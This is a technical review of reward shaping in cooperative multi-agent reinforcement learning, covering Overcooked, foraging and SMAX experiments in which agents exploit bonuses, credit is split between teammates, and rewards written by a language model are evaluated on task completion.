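In the StarCraft example, agents earned points repeatedly by damaging the same enemies. Overcooked agents can similarly collect bonuses for cooking soups that nobody ordered. They can also fail to learn the task because a bonus goes to the cook who takes a step, not to the partner who made that step possible. Urgun and Gungor found both problems, and they changed the rewards and trained new teams so they could test their explanations instead of inferring them from training curves.

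### The experiment

The latest version of their study covers three tasks. In Forced Coordination, the cooks depend on each other for every soup, while in Asymmetric Advantages, each can make soup alone. The third task is Level-Based Foraging with two agents.

A language model wrote candidate rewards as short programs, working from a description of the task and a record of earlier attempts. The researchers' software rejected programs that did not run properly or whose output varied at random, and it limited the size of the bonuses. The researchers then trained new agents from scratch on each remaining program, using the same learning algorithm (MAPPO) and settings every time.

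At each step, agent i learned from the reward

task reward + λ × (bonus for agent i)

where λ is a fixed weight. Because each agent has its own bonus, the researchers could study the effect of credit allocation.

The researchers used five training seeds. They selected rewards by task return alone, so a program gained no advantage just by giving out more bonus points.

An earlier version of the study, which tested four kitchens, already counted invalid deliveries separately. In Coordination Ring, agents trained on the default reward averaged 11.30 invalid deliveries per episode and less than one valid delivery. With the best reward written by the language model, they averaged 0.85 invalid and 7.65 valid deliveries. The results table lists 0.15 valid deliveries for the default reward, but this is probably a misprint for 0.65, which fits both the listed return of 13 and the nearly twelve-fold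 improvement described in the text.

### Soups with no value

In the latest version, agents trained on Overcooked's built-in reward delivered 407 worthless soups in 150 test episodes. Of these, 386 contained one onion instead of three, and the other 21 presumably contained two.

The built-in reward includes 5 points for picking up a cooked soup, even if delivering it earns nothing. With the usual 3 points each for the onion and the dish, a one-onion soup earns 3 + 3 + 5 = 11 bonus points. The 407 soups would have earned about 30 bonus points per episode, all surplus bonus because the task return was zero.

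Agents can make this mistake only in some versions of the game. *Towards Efficient LLM Grounding for Embodied Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024) describes a version in which a cook starts the pot with a separate action, and can do so with only one onion in it. In *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark that also uses Overcooked, cooking starts automatically when a cook adds the third onion. So the same bonuses can lead agents to make useless soups in one version but not in another.

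#### Was the useless soup the best choice?

The agents might have made one-onion soups because these earned the most reward, or because they were easier to discover. The built-in values allow a rough check, which is a separate calculation and not a result of the experiment. Suppose it takes 10 steps to fetch each onion and 30 steps for everything else, including 20 for cooking. If λ is 1, the team earns:

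| Onions in the soup | Bonuses | Task reward | Total | Steps | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 40 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 50 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 17 | 20 | 37 | 60 | 0.62 |

The three-onion soup earns more than twice as much per step as the one-onion soup, and it is still worth more after discounting. With γ = 0.99 and all points arriving when a soup is finished, an endless series of one-onion soups is worth about 22 points, and one of three-onion soups about 45.

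The result does not depend much on the invented times. A three-onion soup needs three times as many onions, but the cooking, the dish and the delivery take no longer. It therefore takes at most three times as long as a one-onion soup, while its total reward is 3.4 times as high. Even if fetching onions took up all the time, one-onion soups would earn more per unit of time only if λ were greater than 1.25.

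The comparison is even clearer for each cook individually, because both receive the full 20 points for a valid delivery. If bonuses go to whoever takes the rewarded step, the cook with the pots in Forced Coordination earns 8 points from a one-onion soup and 34 from a three-onion soup. The cook with the onions and dishes earns 3 and 23, respectively.

Making the useless soup was therefore probably not the best policy under the built-in reward. This suggests that the agents had not finished learning, not that the bonuses had changed which policy was best, although the bonuses still contributed to the problem.

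#### Why one onion is easier to discover

A one-onion soup takes fewer steps, so agents acting at random are more likely to complete one. They can also start the pot too early by accident, and nobody can add the missing onions once cooking has begun. A cook who has just put an onion in a pot is still facing it with empty hands. Of the six actions, interacting starts the pot, three of the four directions turn the cook away, and the remaining two change nothing. A cook choosing at random therefore has a one-in-four chance of starting the pot before turning away.

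After learning to make one-onion soups, the agents have little reason to add a second onion. In the example, the second onion raises the reward only from 0.275 to 0.28 points per step, and it lowers the reward if an onion takes more than 11.25 steps to fetch. Only the third onion brings a large gain, so an agent that improves its behaviour by small changes can easily get stuck before adding it.

Giving the 5 points only for valid soups would make adding a second onion more attractive. One-, two- and three-onion soups would then earn 0.15, 0.18 and 0.62 points per step, so the second onion would increase the reward per step by a fifth. Adding it would remain an improvement as long as each onion took fewer than 30 steps to fetch.

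Yu and colleagues define useful steps more precisely. They call placing an ingredient catastrophic if it reduces the highest reward still possible for that pot from a positive number to zero, and useless if that reward was already zero. If the same standard were applied to starting a pot, starting one with a single onion inside would be catastrophic, because until then the pot could still have produced a 20-point soup.

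### Who receives the bonus

Even bonuses for useful steps can fail if they go to the wrong agent. In Forced Coordination, Urgun and Gungor tested a manually designed reward with two credit rules that gave the team the same total bonus. When the two cooks shared each bonus, the average task return was 65.6, or about 3.3 soups per episode. When only the acting cook received the bonus, the return was 0.4, or about one soup in 50 episodes.

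The usual Overcooked values show how unequal the acting-cook rule is in this kitchen. One three-onion soup brings the following rewards:

| | Cook with onions and dishes | Cook with pots |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses, paid to the acting cook | 3 | 14 |
| Bonuses, shared equally | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Task reward | 20 | 20 |

The cook with the onions, the supplier, must carry every onion to the dividing counter, but the partner puts them in the pot. If bonuses go only to the acting cook, the partner receives all 9 points for the onions, and the supplier earns nothing from them until the team delivers a soup.

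That is a serious problem early in training, when the team rarely delivers anything. Suppose the partner puts one in three of the supplied onions in a pot, five steps after receiving it, but only one onion in 1,000 contributes to a delivered soup, about 60 steps later. If the cooks share bonuses, the supplier gets 1.5 points for each onion put in a pot, so with γ = 0.99 the expected bonus for passing an onion is about 0.48 points. If the acting cook keeps the bonuses, the supplier can expect only its task reward, about 0.01 points per onion. That average is hard to distinguish from zero because it is small and comes from rare, large rewards.

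The supplier can earn one bonus on its own, by picking up a dish. Yu and colleagues count the pickup as useful if no dishes are on the counters and the cooks hold fewer dishes than there are soups under way. A supplier may therefore learn to pick up a dish for 3 points, but it gets no bonus for passing the dish on and can't carry onions while holding it.

When the supplier stops supplying, its partner has nothing to put in the pots and also stops earning bonuses, so neither cook has much reward to learn from. The supplier would still earn the most in the long run by helping to deliver soups, since each one earns it 20 points. Like the one-onion soup, this failure probably comes from how the agents learn rather than from which behaviour ultimately earns the most reward.

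#### The effect in the repaired reward

Urgun and Gungor repeated the test with a reward they had already repaired to deal with the worthless soups, and found that credit allocation still mattered. Switching from shared bonuses to acting-cook bonuses reduced the task return by 67.7 points and useful placements from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode.

If the useful placements are onions put in pots, the team put in 11.7 fewer per episode, enough for 3.9 soups. The return fell by the equivalent of about 3.4 soups. The missing onions can therefore explain most of the lost deliveries, even if the cooks got no worse at serving.

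#### Why some learners would not show the effect

Many training programs combine the agents' rewards into one team reward before learning. For example, *Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) trains teams on the average of the individual rewards at every step. The average is 1.5 whether the acting cook receives 3 points and the partner 0, or both receive 1.5, so changing the credit rule cannot affect training.

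If the software has already shared the bonuses among the agents, a null result reflects only that sharing, so it isn't evidence that credit allocation is unimportant. *MEAL* shares the bonuses in the reward itself, which gives the team those for onions, dishes and soups jointly.

Sheng and Paleja's results are consistent with the benefit of sharing. With MAPPO and no additional shaping, their pairs earned an average return of 280.8 in Forced Coordination, over 12 seeds. This figure seems to include bonuses. In another kitchen, five of their six methods had a best score of exactly 315, which matches nine soups at 34 points each (9 for onions, 5 for the pickup and 20 for the delivery) plus three more onions. By the same count, 280.8 points correspond to about eight soups. But Sheng and Paleja trained each team for 30 million steps, compared with about 410,000 in Urgun and Gungor's experiments,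 so longer training could also explain the good result.

### Does acting-cook credit always fail?

The usual bonuses, which go to the cook who acts, can work in Forced Coordination. In later experiments with the JaxMARL software, Urgun trained pairs on them and used the pairs' average task return as the 100% mark for comparing other rewards, so that average must have been above zero. Its standard error over ten seeds was 3.4%. If even one of the ten pairs had delivered nothing, the standard error would have been at least 11%, so all ten must have learned to deliver soups.

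Those teams trained for about 5 million steps, roughly 12 times as many as in the earlier study. This fits the explanation that crediting only the acting cook delays learning but does not prevent it. Unlike in the earlier study, however, the cooks chose their actions with the same neural network, so what one cook learned could also change the other's behaviour. The simulator was also different, and the later study did not compare bonuses for the acting cook with shared bonuses.

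Another reason for caution is that, in an earlier version of Urgun and Gungor's paper, the default reward produced 1.60 valid soups per episode in Forced Coordination. That version reports variation between test episodes but not between training runs, so a single lucky run might account for the result.

Learning with a similar reward can be unreliable. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) trained cooks independently in Forced Coordination, each with its own networks. Each cook received bonuses for its own actions and half of the soup reward. Over 25 seeds, the average final return was 3.10 and the median was zero, so at least half of the teams earned nothing.

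Another method, which takes into account how one agent's actions affect what its partner learns, raised the average to 4.77 points, but one team earned 117 points and the other 24 together earned only about 2. The median was still zero. Because all the teams used the same credit rule, the experiment doesn't show whether sharing the bonuses would have helped.

In kitchens where one cook can do all the work, sharing bonuses gives an idle cook less reason to start working, because it receives half of every bonus its partner earns. This matters less in Forced Coordination, where the team cannot deliver anything if either cook is idle. A designer can also share some bonuses and leave others with the acting cook. One reward in Urgun's later study shared part of the credit for producing soup, steered the cooks according to what the kitchen needed, and took walls into account when measuring routes.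 With this reward, the team in a kitchen called Bottleneck began using a second pot that had stood empty, and deliveries in the recorded episodes rose from nine to twelve. Because the reward changed in several ways at once, the sharing may or may not have caused the improvement.

A StarCraft-like battle in the same study is a similar example. An early draft of the reward penalised each unit individually for dying, and the team won 22 of 256 test battles. Urgun's language model then removed the individual penalties but kept a shared incentive to preserve the team. The team trained on this revision won 238 of 256. An individual penalty can encourage a unit to stay safe while others fight, but the revision also changed the rewards for attacking, evading and ending the battle, and the test used only one training seed.

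#### Paying for the handoff

Sheng and Paleja tested rewarding the supplier directly for each handoff in Pipeline, a kitchen where three agents do best by passing items along a line. They gave a bonus whenever one agent put an item down and another picked it up soon afterwards. The average return was 48.0 with the bonus and 105.1 without it. In some runs the agents passed items back and forth to collect the bonus, while in others they largely ignored it. The standard deviation across the 12 seeds was 47.7, almost as large as the average.

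Two agents can collect a handoff bonus repeatedly by passing the same onion back and forth. A shared bonus for putting onions in pots is safer because the agents cannot take an onion back out and collect the bonus for it again.

Sheng and Paleja had more success when they rewarded an agent for making a teammate's follow-up more likely. Their software finds the next action that would most change the positions of agents and objects or who is holding what. It then estimates the probability that a teammate will take that action within four steps, with and without taking into account what the first agent just did. If the first agent's action raises the probability from 20% to 50%, the agent earns 0.3 points times a fixed weight. The average return in Pipeline rose from 105.1 to 155.5. One weakness of the method is that a follow-up can change the kitchen a great deal without helping to make a soup.

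### Checking which actions a reward favours

Task return shows that a reward has failed, but not which part of it is responsible. Urgun and Gungor therefore checked the rewards for particular actions. The procedure is:

1. Choose a state from a recorded episode in which an agent could take the action in question, such as picking up a soup.
2. Restore that state in the simulator, let the agent take the action, and note its reward.
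3. Restore the same state, make the agent stay still, and note its reward again.
4. Subtract the reward for staying still from the reward for acting.
5. Check whether the sign is right. It should be positive for a useful action and should not be positive for a useless one.

The partner has to do the same thing in both replays, or its action could cause the difference. With the built-in Overcooked bonuses, three such checks would give these results:

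| Recorded state | Action | Reward for acting | Reward for staying still | Difference | Desired sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook with a dish beside a finished three-onion soup | Pick up the soup | 5 | 0 | +5 | Positive |
| Cook with a dish beside a finished one-onion soup | Pick up the soup | 5 | 0 | +5 | Zero or negative |
| Supplier with a needed onion at the dividing counter | Put it on the counter | 0 | 0 | 0 | Positive |

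The reward for acting should be compared with the reward for staying still, because it can be misleading on its own. If a program deducts 0.1 points at every step, a useful action might bring −0.05 and staying still −0.1. The reward for acting is negative, but it is still 0.05 higher than the reward for staying still. Discounting can also make a potential-based bonus negative when an agent stays still.

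The check is quick because it needs no training, but it covers only one step. In the last row of the table, the difference would still be zero if the cooks shared their bonuses, because the supplier receives its share only when the partner puts the onion in a pot. To see the benefit of sharing, an evaluator would have to continue both replays for several steps. An action that forms part of a loop can also pass a one-step check. For example, picking up an onion that a teammate has just put down can look useful in a single step, even if the cooks are only repeating the same exchange.

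Someone also has to decide in advance which actions are useful, and this depends on the task. In Overcooked it requires knowing the recipes, while in foraging it depends on which food the partner is approaching. The study's diagnostics were specific to each task, so a designer has to build new ones to use the method elsewhere.

#### Why general measures can miss the problem

The earlier version of the study used more general measures. One was payoff imbalance, which for two agents is approximately

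|S₁ − S₂| ÷ (|S₁| + |S₂|)

where S₁ and S₂ are their discounted bonus returns. It is 0 when both agents receive the same amount and 1 when one of them receives everything. In Forced Coordination, the measure fell in later generations of rewards written by the language model, as the bonuses became more evenly divided and the returns improved. This agrees with the later finding that sharing helps.

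But the measure cannot distinguish useful soups from worthless ones. With acting-cook bonuses and no discounting, a valid three-onion soup brings the cooks 14 and 3 points, an imbalance of 11 ÷ 17 = 0.65. A worthless one-onion soup brings them 8 and 3 points, an imbalance of 5 ÷ 11 = 0.45, so by this measure the team making worthless soups has the better reward.

Another measure, incentive alignment, is the correlation between the bonuses that the two agents receive at each step. If they share every bonus equally, the correlation is 1 no matter what they cook. Checking individual actions takes more work, but it can show that the 5 points for a worthless soup are the problem.

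### Repairing the reward

Urgun and Gungor describe how a reward improved over several rounds of repair. The average task return rose from 2.0, or one soup in ten episodes, to 128.7, or about 6.4 soups per episode.

In one round, the reward no longer favoured the bad action but had no other improvement, and the return was 0. A designer who looked only at that result might have concluded that the diagnosis was wrong and restored the old bonus.

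A better explanation is that removing a bad incentive doesn't teach agents what to do instead. The study's teams also earned 0.0 in the two kitchens when they trained on the task reward alone. Agents that no longer earn anything for a worthless soup, but still have no usable signal for supplying onions or filling a pot, may learn nothing. The later gain must have come from the other changes, or from combining them with removing the bad incentive.

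A designer can diagnose a reward by looking for useless actions that earn a bonus and necessary actions that don't. In Forced Coordination, the designer could follow one valid soup from the onion dispenser to the serving counter and check at each step whether the cook responsible has a reason to continue. A missing reason matters most at an early step, because the agents can't earn the later bonuses until they get past it.

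The improvement from 2.0 to 128.7 is too large to dismiss as a small variation between runs, but it is less clear how reliably the method would find such a reward. The researchers ran only one search per condition. The five training seeds don't show what the language model would have written in a second search, which could have found the solution sooner or missed it altogether.

### Foraging towards different targets

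In Level-Based Foraging, by contrast, the agents could learn the task from its reward alone. The manually designed bonuses helped them learn faster, but the final return was lower with the bonuses (0.664) than without them (0.704).

These returns correspond to about 2.0 and 2.1 of the three items per episode. Faster early learning did not lead to a clearly better team. But with five seeds and large differences between runs, the gap is not good evidence that the bonuses made the final teams worse.

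The bonuses also had a flaw that the returns alone would not have shown. Urgun and Gungor found that the bonuses rewarded each agent for approaching its nearest food, even if this meant leaving a target it shared with its partner. Collecting an item takes both agents, so an agent that reaches its nearest item may be unable to collect it.

Suppose two agents stand on a line, one at square 0 and the other at square 6, with food at squares −3 and 5. The second agent is already next to the food at square 5, so the first agent should move right to join it. But the food at square −3 is closer to the first agent, so it earns a bonus for moving left. If each agent follows its own bonus, they end up next to different food, and neither can collect any alone.

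A designer could instead add up both agents' distances to each item and reward them for reducing the smallest sum. In the example, the sum is 5 + 1 = 6 for the food at square 5 and 3 + 9 = 12 for the food at square −3. Moving right reduces the smaller sum to 5, while moving left raises it to 7, so the bonus now rewards the correct move. If the software calculates the bonus, the agents would need to know each other's positions only during training.

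A potential-based version of the original bonus might not solve the problem, because it would still encourage the agents to walk towards different items early in training.

Every team in Urgun and Gungor's experiments had only two agents, so it was always obvious which partner might share a bonus. In a larger team, a designer has to decide whether to share a bonus and with which agents. If ten agents split 3 points equally, each receives 0.3, including those that had nothing to do with the step. The agent that made the step possible then gets a weaker signal, while the others receive credit for whatever they happened to be doing. Sharing bonuses only among the agents that contributed would avoid this, but the designer would first need a way to identify them.

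## Testing whether shaping improves task completion

Training new teams on changed rewards, as Urgun and Gungor did, can also show whether the bonuses helped the team complete more tasks. If a team trained with bonuses delivers eight soups, the bonuses may not have helped, because the team might have delivered eight, or even ten, without them.

### The controlled test

To find out, a researcher can train the same learner on four different rewards:

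1. the task reward alone
2. the task reward plus the usual bonuses at constant weight
3. the task reward plus the same bonuses, annealed to zero well before training ends
4. the task reward plus a redesigned bonus, such as a potential-based one or one that the cooks share.

The researcher keeps the network, learning settings, number of training steps and test partners the same for every reward, then scores every team on sparse return, with no bonuses in the test. Each reward uses the same list of training seeds, so none benefits from luckier starting networks. With ten seeds, the test takes 40 training runs.

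Scoring methods on task completion instead of reward can change which one ranks first. In *DC-Ada* (2026), a study of robot teams whose members have different sensors, one method earned the highest reward for mapping an area, but another had by far the highest success rate.

| Comparison | What it isolates | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bonuses and task reward alone | Whether the bonuses helped within this amount of training | Whether the team without bonuses would have caught up later |
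| Annealed and constant bonuses | Whether keeping the bonuses to the end helps or hurts | Whether a faster or slower schedule would do better |
| Redesigned and usual bonuses, on the same schedule | Whether the choice of bonus matters | Which of several changes made the difference |

The first comparison is hard to interpret when the team without bonuses scores zero. Shcherbinin and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm could not learn Forced Coordination within a million steps without shaping. This shows that the agents needed shaping to learn that quickly, but they might have learned without it given more steps.

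Easy tasks have the opposite problem. On the smaller foraging maps that Wu and colleagues used, teams reached the maximum score with or without bonuses, so they could differ only in how fast they learned.

Their results also show that a conclusion about a bonus drawn from one learner may not hold for another. On the 10-by-10 map where fixed bonuses lowered QMIX's best score, they slightly sped up MAPPO's learning. MAPPO reached the maximum of 1.00 either way, but its average score during training was 0.91 with the bonuses and 0.84 without them. On a 15-by-15 map with three agents and four food items, the fixed bonuses raised MAPPO's best score from 0.75 to 0.84, but the standard deviations were 0.12 and 0.10, so the difference could be due to chance. QMIX barely learned on that map with any of the rewards.

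A redesigned bonus may also outperform the old one only because someone spent more effort on it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends giving every method a comparable tuning budget. If a researcher tries 20 versions of the new bonus, they should also try 20 versions of the old one, for example with different weights.

The same review recommends testing a deliberately misleading bonus. In Overcooked, this could be 3 points for putting an onion on a counter far from the pots. If deliveries rise as much with this bonus as with the useful one, the benefit probably doesn't come from rewarding the right steps. Agents may instead explore more when any bonus is available.

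*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) makes a similar comparison with a language-model agent that plans trips. It tests frequent rewards, less frequent ones, a reward for success alone, and a reward that shifts from frequent to sparse during training. All four versions use the same training data, starting models and settings. The comparison has no second agent, so it can't show how a bonus affects partners who are learning from each other.

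### Training without bonuses: the CooT ablation

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, tested how much the bonuses contribute by removing them from two methods that prepare Overcooked agents for unfamiliar partners, HSP and Maximum Entropy Population (MEP). HSP trains an agent with partners that have different preferences. MEP trains an agent with a group of partners that it pushes to behave in varied ways. The ablated versions, HSP-Sparse and MEP-Sparse, train on the task reward alone.

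The researchers tested the agents with 10 unfamiliar partners in most kitchens and with 15 in the kitchen with several recipes. Each figure below is the average sparse return over three training seeds, with the standard deviation. Episodes lasted 200 steps instead of the usual 400, and a return of 40 means two soups per episode.

| Kitchen | HSP-Sparse | HSP | MEP-Sparse | MEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
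| Asymmetric Advantages | 130.9 ± 5.2 | 134.0 ± 2.2 | 133.5 ± 3.8 | 127.4 ± 5.7 |
| Bothway Coordination | 41.8 ± 37.0 | 55.0 ± 3.6 | 13.1 ± 3.7 | 22.8 ± 5.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 10.2 ± 10.1 | 41.1 ± 10.0 | 4.6 ± 1.4 | 40.3 ± 3.5 |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | −1.9 ± 1.7 | 29.4 ± 3.8 | 5.6 ± 10.6 | 16.6 ± 1.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 8.3 ± 4.6 | 21.4 ± 1.7 | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 1.9 ± 0.4 |

Removing the bonuses made no clear difference in the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where each cook can make soup alone. Across the other four kitchens, removing them reduced HSP's average return by 60%, from 36.7 to 14.6, and MEP's by 69%, from 20.4 to 6.4.

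Urgun and Gungor's teams earned nothing in Asymmetric Advantages on the task reward alone, which may seem to conflict with the result here. The most likely explanation is that their runs were very short.

In Counter Circuit, MEP averaged about 2 points per episode, or one soup every ten episodes, with or without bonuses. Bonuses can help agents learn the recipe faster, but they didn't make MEP work with unfamiliar partners in that kitchen.

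The large spread for HSP-Sparse in Bothway Coordination suggests that bonuses may also make learning more reliable. Two runs at about 63 points and one near zero would produce the published average and standard deviation. If so, the successful runs were at least as good as those with bonuses, and the bonuses mainly prevented a failure. Other combinations of scores fit too, so the individual results would be more useful than the average.

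The published overall averages for HSP-Sparse and MEP-Sparse (38.8 and 34.0) differ from the averages across the five kitchens (37.9 and 31.8), but not by enough to affect the conclusion. The return of −1.9 is also odd, since the reward supposedly only adds 20 points per soup. That kitchen probably deducts points for some mistake, such as serving the wrong recipe.

A larger uncertainty is when in training the bonuses mattered. HSP and MEP first train a group of partners and then train the final agent with them. If the researchers removed the bonuses from both stages, the final agent had to learn without bonuses and with less capable partners. To separate the two effects, they could have kept the original partners and removed the bonuses only from the second stage. HSP also rewards its partners for particular events to give them preferences, so partners that had learned parts of the recipe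 may have helped even HSP-Sparse.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues say their method, CooT, relies only on sparse reward. It averaged 68.8 points over the five kitchens, more than HSP or MEP with bonuses. But CooT learns by imitating agents from the HSP training population, and those agents probably learned with bonuses. Its high score is therefore weak evidence that a team can do without shaping.

The ablation compares only two of the four rewards in the controlled test. The researchers explain that designers commonly anneal bonuses because agents will not receive them after training, but the ablation tests neither constant bonuses nor a redesigned bonus.

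### A redesigned reward on unseen scenarios: GARDEN

In the GARDEN study of October 2026, Urgun tested whether a reward redesigned for some kitchens in Overcooked, or some battles in the StarCraft-like game SMAX, would also help new teams learn in other kitchens or battles. A language model wrote one reward program for each game.

For each game, the language model worked with three development scenarios. It could read the game's code, examine recordings of the agents and write its own programs to analyse them. It proposed two rewards in each of three rounds and could test drafts of each reward in up to two full training runs before submitting it.

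A fixed formula then chose one of the six rewards. For each development scenario, it calculated

(new sparse return − default sparse return) ÷ the larger of 1 and the default return

and averaged the three results. In Overcooked, this is the relative improvement, so going from 40 points to 60 counts as 0.5. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so in SMAX the formula uses the plain difference. A kitchen where the default performs badly can dominate the choice, because going from 5 points to 20 counts as 3, while going from 200 to 240 counts as only 0.2.

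Urgun then froze the chosen programs and used them to train new teams from scratch in four scenarios that the language model had not seen. Two were kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. The other two were battles, one with ten marines against eleven and one between teams of ten whose unit types and starting positions changed every time. Urgun trained ten teams with each reward, using the same ten seeds for every reward and about 5 million steps per team.

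For the battles, the study also included two simpler methods in which a language model wrote the rewards. In the fixed diagnostics method, the model received only standard reports on training. The Eureka-inspired method, named after an earlier system for writing rewards, had the model use standard feedback to repeatedly revise the best reward so far. The table gives averages and standard errors, and the kitchen results are percentages of the average task return under the default reward.

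| Training reward | Forced Coordination, return | Counter Circuit, return | 10 marines against 11, wins | Randomized battle, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100% ± 3.4 | 100% ± 4.3 | 27.3% ± 1.0 | 74.6% ± 1.8 |
| GARDEN | 158.2% ± 6.8 | 152.5% ± 15.8 | 96.1% ± 0.9 | 83.6% ± 0.9 |
| Fixed diagnostics | Not tested | Not tested | 91.2% ± 0.7 | 77.1% ± 0.9 |
| Eureka-inspired | Not tested | Not tested | 87.6% ± 0.9 | 70.8% ± 0.9 |

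GARDEN's reward improved task completion in all four scenarios. Against eleven marines, the gain was 68.8 percentage points, far too large for the choice of seeds to explain. In the randomized battle, it was 9.0 points, still more than four times its standard error.

The gain in Counter Circuit is less consistent. A standard error of 15.8 over ten teams means a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points, so some teams may have done no better than the default average. The percentages also don't show the number of soups, so a rise of 52.5% could be from about two soups to three or from about ten to fifteen.

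Against eleven marines, even the weakest of the three new rewards gained 60 points. Most of the improvement in that battle therefore didn't require GARDEN's more elaborate design process, and the default reward was probably a poor fit.

In the randomized battle, the Eureka-inspired reward scored 70.8%, against 74.6% for the default. The difference is slightly less than twice its standard error, so it could be chance. The same reward gained 60 points in the other battle, so a redesigned bonus needs testing in each setting where it will be used.

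#### Two examples from development

The language model found the unused pot in the Bottleneck kitchen by analysing eight episodes, and then revised its first draft. The revision raised deliveries in the recorded episodes from nine to twelve and, in a separate test of 64 episodes, raised the average task return by 33.5%.

Teams trained on the draft reward for five marines against six won 22 of 256 battles, while those trained on the revised version won 238, with the same seed and training time. The language model revised the draft after examining the fights, including missed chances to fire. The reward that Urgun finally tested on unseen scenarios was neither this draft nor the Bottleneck one.

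#### How strong was the baseline?

Urgun held the bonuses constant instead of annealing them (gradually reducing them), as the usual Overcooked configuration does. The default and new rewards followed the same schedule, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But if annealing would have helped the default teams deliver more soups, the gains of 58.2% and 52.5% overstate the new reward's advantage over the usual set-up. This concern applies more to the kitchens than to the battles, because annealing is part of the Overcooked configuration.

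The size of the bonuses may also have mattered. Urgun multiplied the new reward's bonuses by 0.1 in Overcooked and 0.01 in SMAX, but used the default bonuses at full strength. Training agents on the default reward with its bonuses at several weights would show whether part of the gain came from giving bonuses less weight rather than from choosing better ones.

The new rewards also received more tuning than the default, which was not adjusted. Testing six candidates in three development scenarios takes 18 training runs, and testing drafts could add another 12. The two rival methods had the same limits on candidates and draft tests, but GARDEN made 155 requests to the language model compared with their 18, and used over four times as much input text. Its lead over them may be partly due to this extra use of the language model.

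As in the credit study, Urgun ran only one search for each method, so another search might not find an equally good reward. One of the two unseen battles had also appeared in pilot experiments, although the language model had no access to it.

The study did not train any teams on the task reward alone, so it can't show whether the default bonuses helped. In the battle against eleven marines, a team trained only to win might have done better or worse than 27.3%.

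### Annealed and constant bonuses

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly compare annealed and constant bonuses for teams. Several studies use annealing without testing whether it helps.

In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), two agents cook burritos. They share the reward for a delivery equally, but each receives bonuses only for its own actions. The bonuses shrink towards zero so that the agents end up learning mainly from deliveries.

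*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) anneals the Overcooked bonuses linearly to zero over 60 million steps, the full length of training. The agents therefore never train on the soup reward alone.

The learning rate, which controls how much an agent changes after each batch of experience, also falls in that study. It rises during the first tenth of training and then falls along a cosine curve. If the curve ends at zero, the learning rate is only about 3% of its peak when the bonuses are down to 10% of their original weight. The agents can then change very little when their reward is closest to the sparse reward for completing the task.

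Experiments with single robots offer indirect evidence. In *AtomicRL* (2026), a robot arm learns long tasks made up of subtasks. With the study's own learning algorithm, rewards for completing whole subtasks worked better than more frequent rewards for progress. The paper suggests that frequent rewards help at first but later distract the robot from the final goal, so it gradually reduces them during training.

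The same could happen in a team, but annealing might also cause a problem that a single robot doesn't have. As the bonuses shrink, one cook may change its behaviour before the other, and a partner that relied on the old routine must then adapt. Only an experiment with teams can show whether this matters. It would need to test more than one annealing schedule, since *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* found no general rule for how fast a bonus should change.

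### Temporary and lasting gaps

A team that collects many bonuses but completes few tasks may just need more training. Agents often learn the early steps of a task before the later ones, so a gap between bonuses and completions is normal halfway through training. To find out whether the gap will last, a researcher can extend the training, gradually reduce the bonuses to zero, and then continue on the task reward alone.

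The test works best with two copies of the same team, both trained for the same number of additional steps. The first copy keeps its bonuses. The second copy's bonuses shrink to zero over the first half of those steps, so it learns only from the task reward in the second half. Without the first copy, the researcher couldn't tell whether an improvement came from removing the bonuses or from the extra training. Wu and colleagues use a similar control when they test new bonuses partway through a run.

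| Copy that keeps the bonuses | Copy that loses them | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Completions rise | Completions rise about as much | The gap was temporary and the team needed more training |
| Completions stay low | Completions rise | The bonuses were keeping the team from finishing tasks |
| Completions stay low | Completions stay low | The team is stuck or lacks a necessary skill |
| Completions rise | Completions fall | The team still needed the bonuses to learn |

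The researcher should look at completions as well as the gap. Cooks that stop cooking when they lose their bonuses leave no unserved soups, so their surplus bonus disappears even though they have become worse at the task.

If the bonuses make it profitable to leave soups unserved, the researcher can estimate when annealing should remove that incentive. Suppose again that a soup takes c steps to make and d more to deliver and return, and let w be the current weight of the bonuses. Abandoning every soup earns 17w/c points per step, and delivering every soup earns (17w + 20)/(c + d). Abandoning pays more only if

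w > 20c ÷ 17d

With c = 40 and d = 80, the threshold is about 0.59. If the bonuses shrink steadily from full weight, delivering becomes the better choice about 41% of the way through the annealing period. A rise in deliveries that starts soon after that point would support this explanation, though agents may take time to discover that the incentives have changed.

Urgun's learning rate fell linearly over the GARDEN runs, so training one of those teams further at its final rate would change it very little. Both copies need the same learning rate, high enough for them to learn something new. Removing the bonuses abruptly can temporarily lower task completion, because the agents' estimates of future reward still include the bonuses. Testing right away could make them seem more necessary than they are.

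More training can also create a gap between reward and success. The StarCraft team that farmed shields had been winning almost every battle before its win rate fell. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a single agent. When the researchers used a measure of progress directly as the reward, the success rate rose and then fell, while the reward kept increasing.

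The agent could earn a high reward in attempts that failed. A likely reason is that an agent rewarded at every step for its current level of progress can keep earning by staying close to the goal. At a progress level of 0.9, waiting 100 steps earns 90 points. Learning remained stable in the full method, which used the change in progress as a potential-based bonus.

A gap between two training methods can be temporary too. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), an agent had to complete three subtasks in order. With shaping, it finished learning in 75 episodes. Without shaping, it scored only 5.67% on the study's measure of success by then, but it eventually reached a similar maximum score.

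Teams trained with Urgun and Gungor's repaired reward led those trained with a simpler language-model design by 22.1 points in Forced Coordination after the standard training, but by only 4.9 points after twice as much training. The repaired reward is still useful when training time is limited, but its early lead is weak evidence of how well the teams will eventually perform.

### What a gain in completion supports

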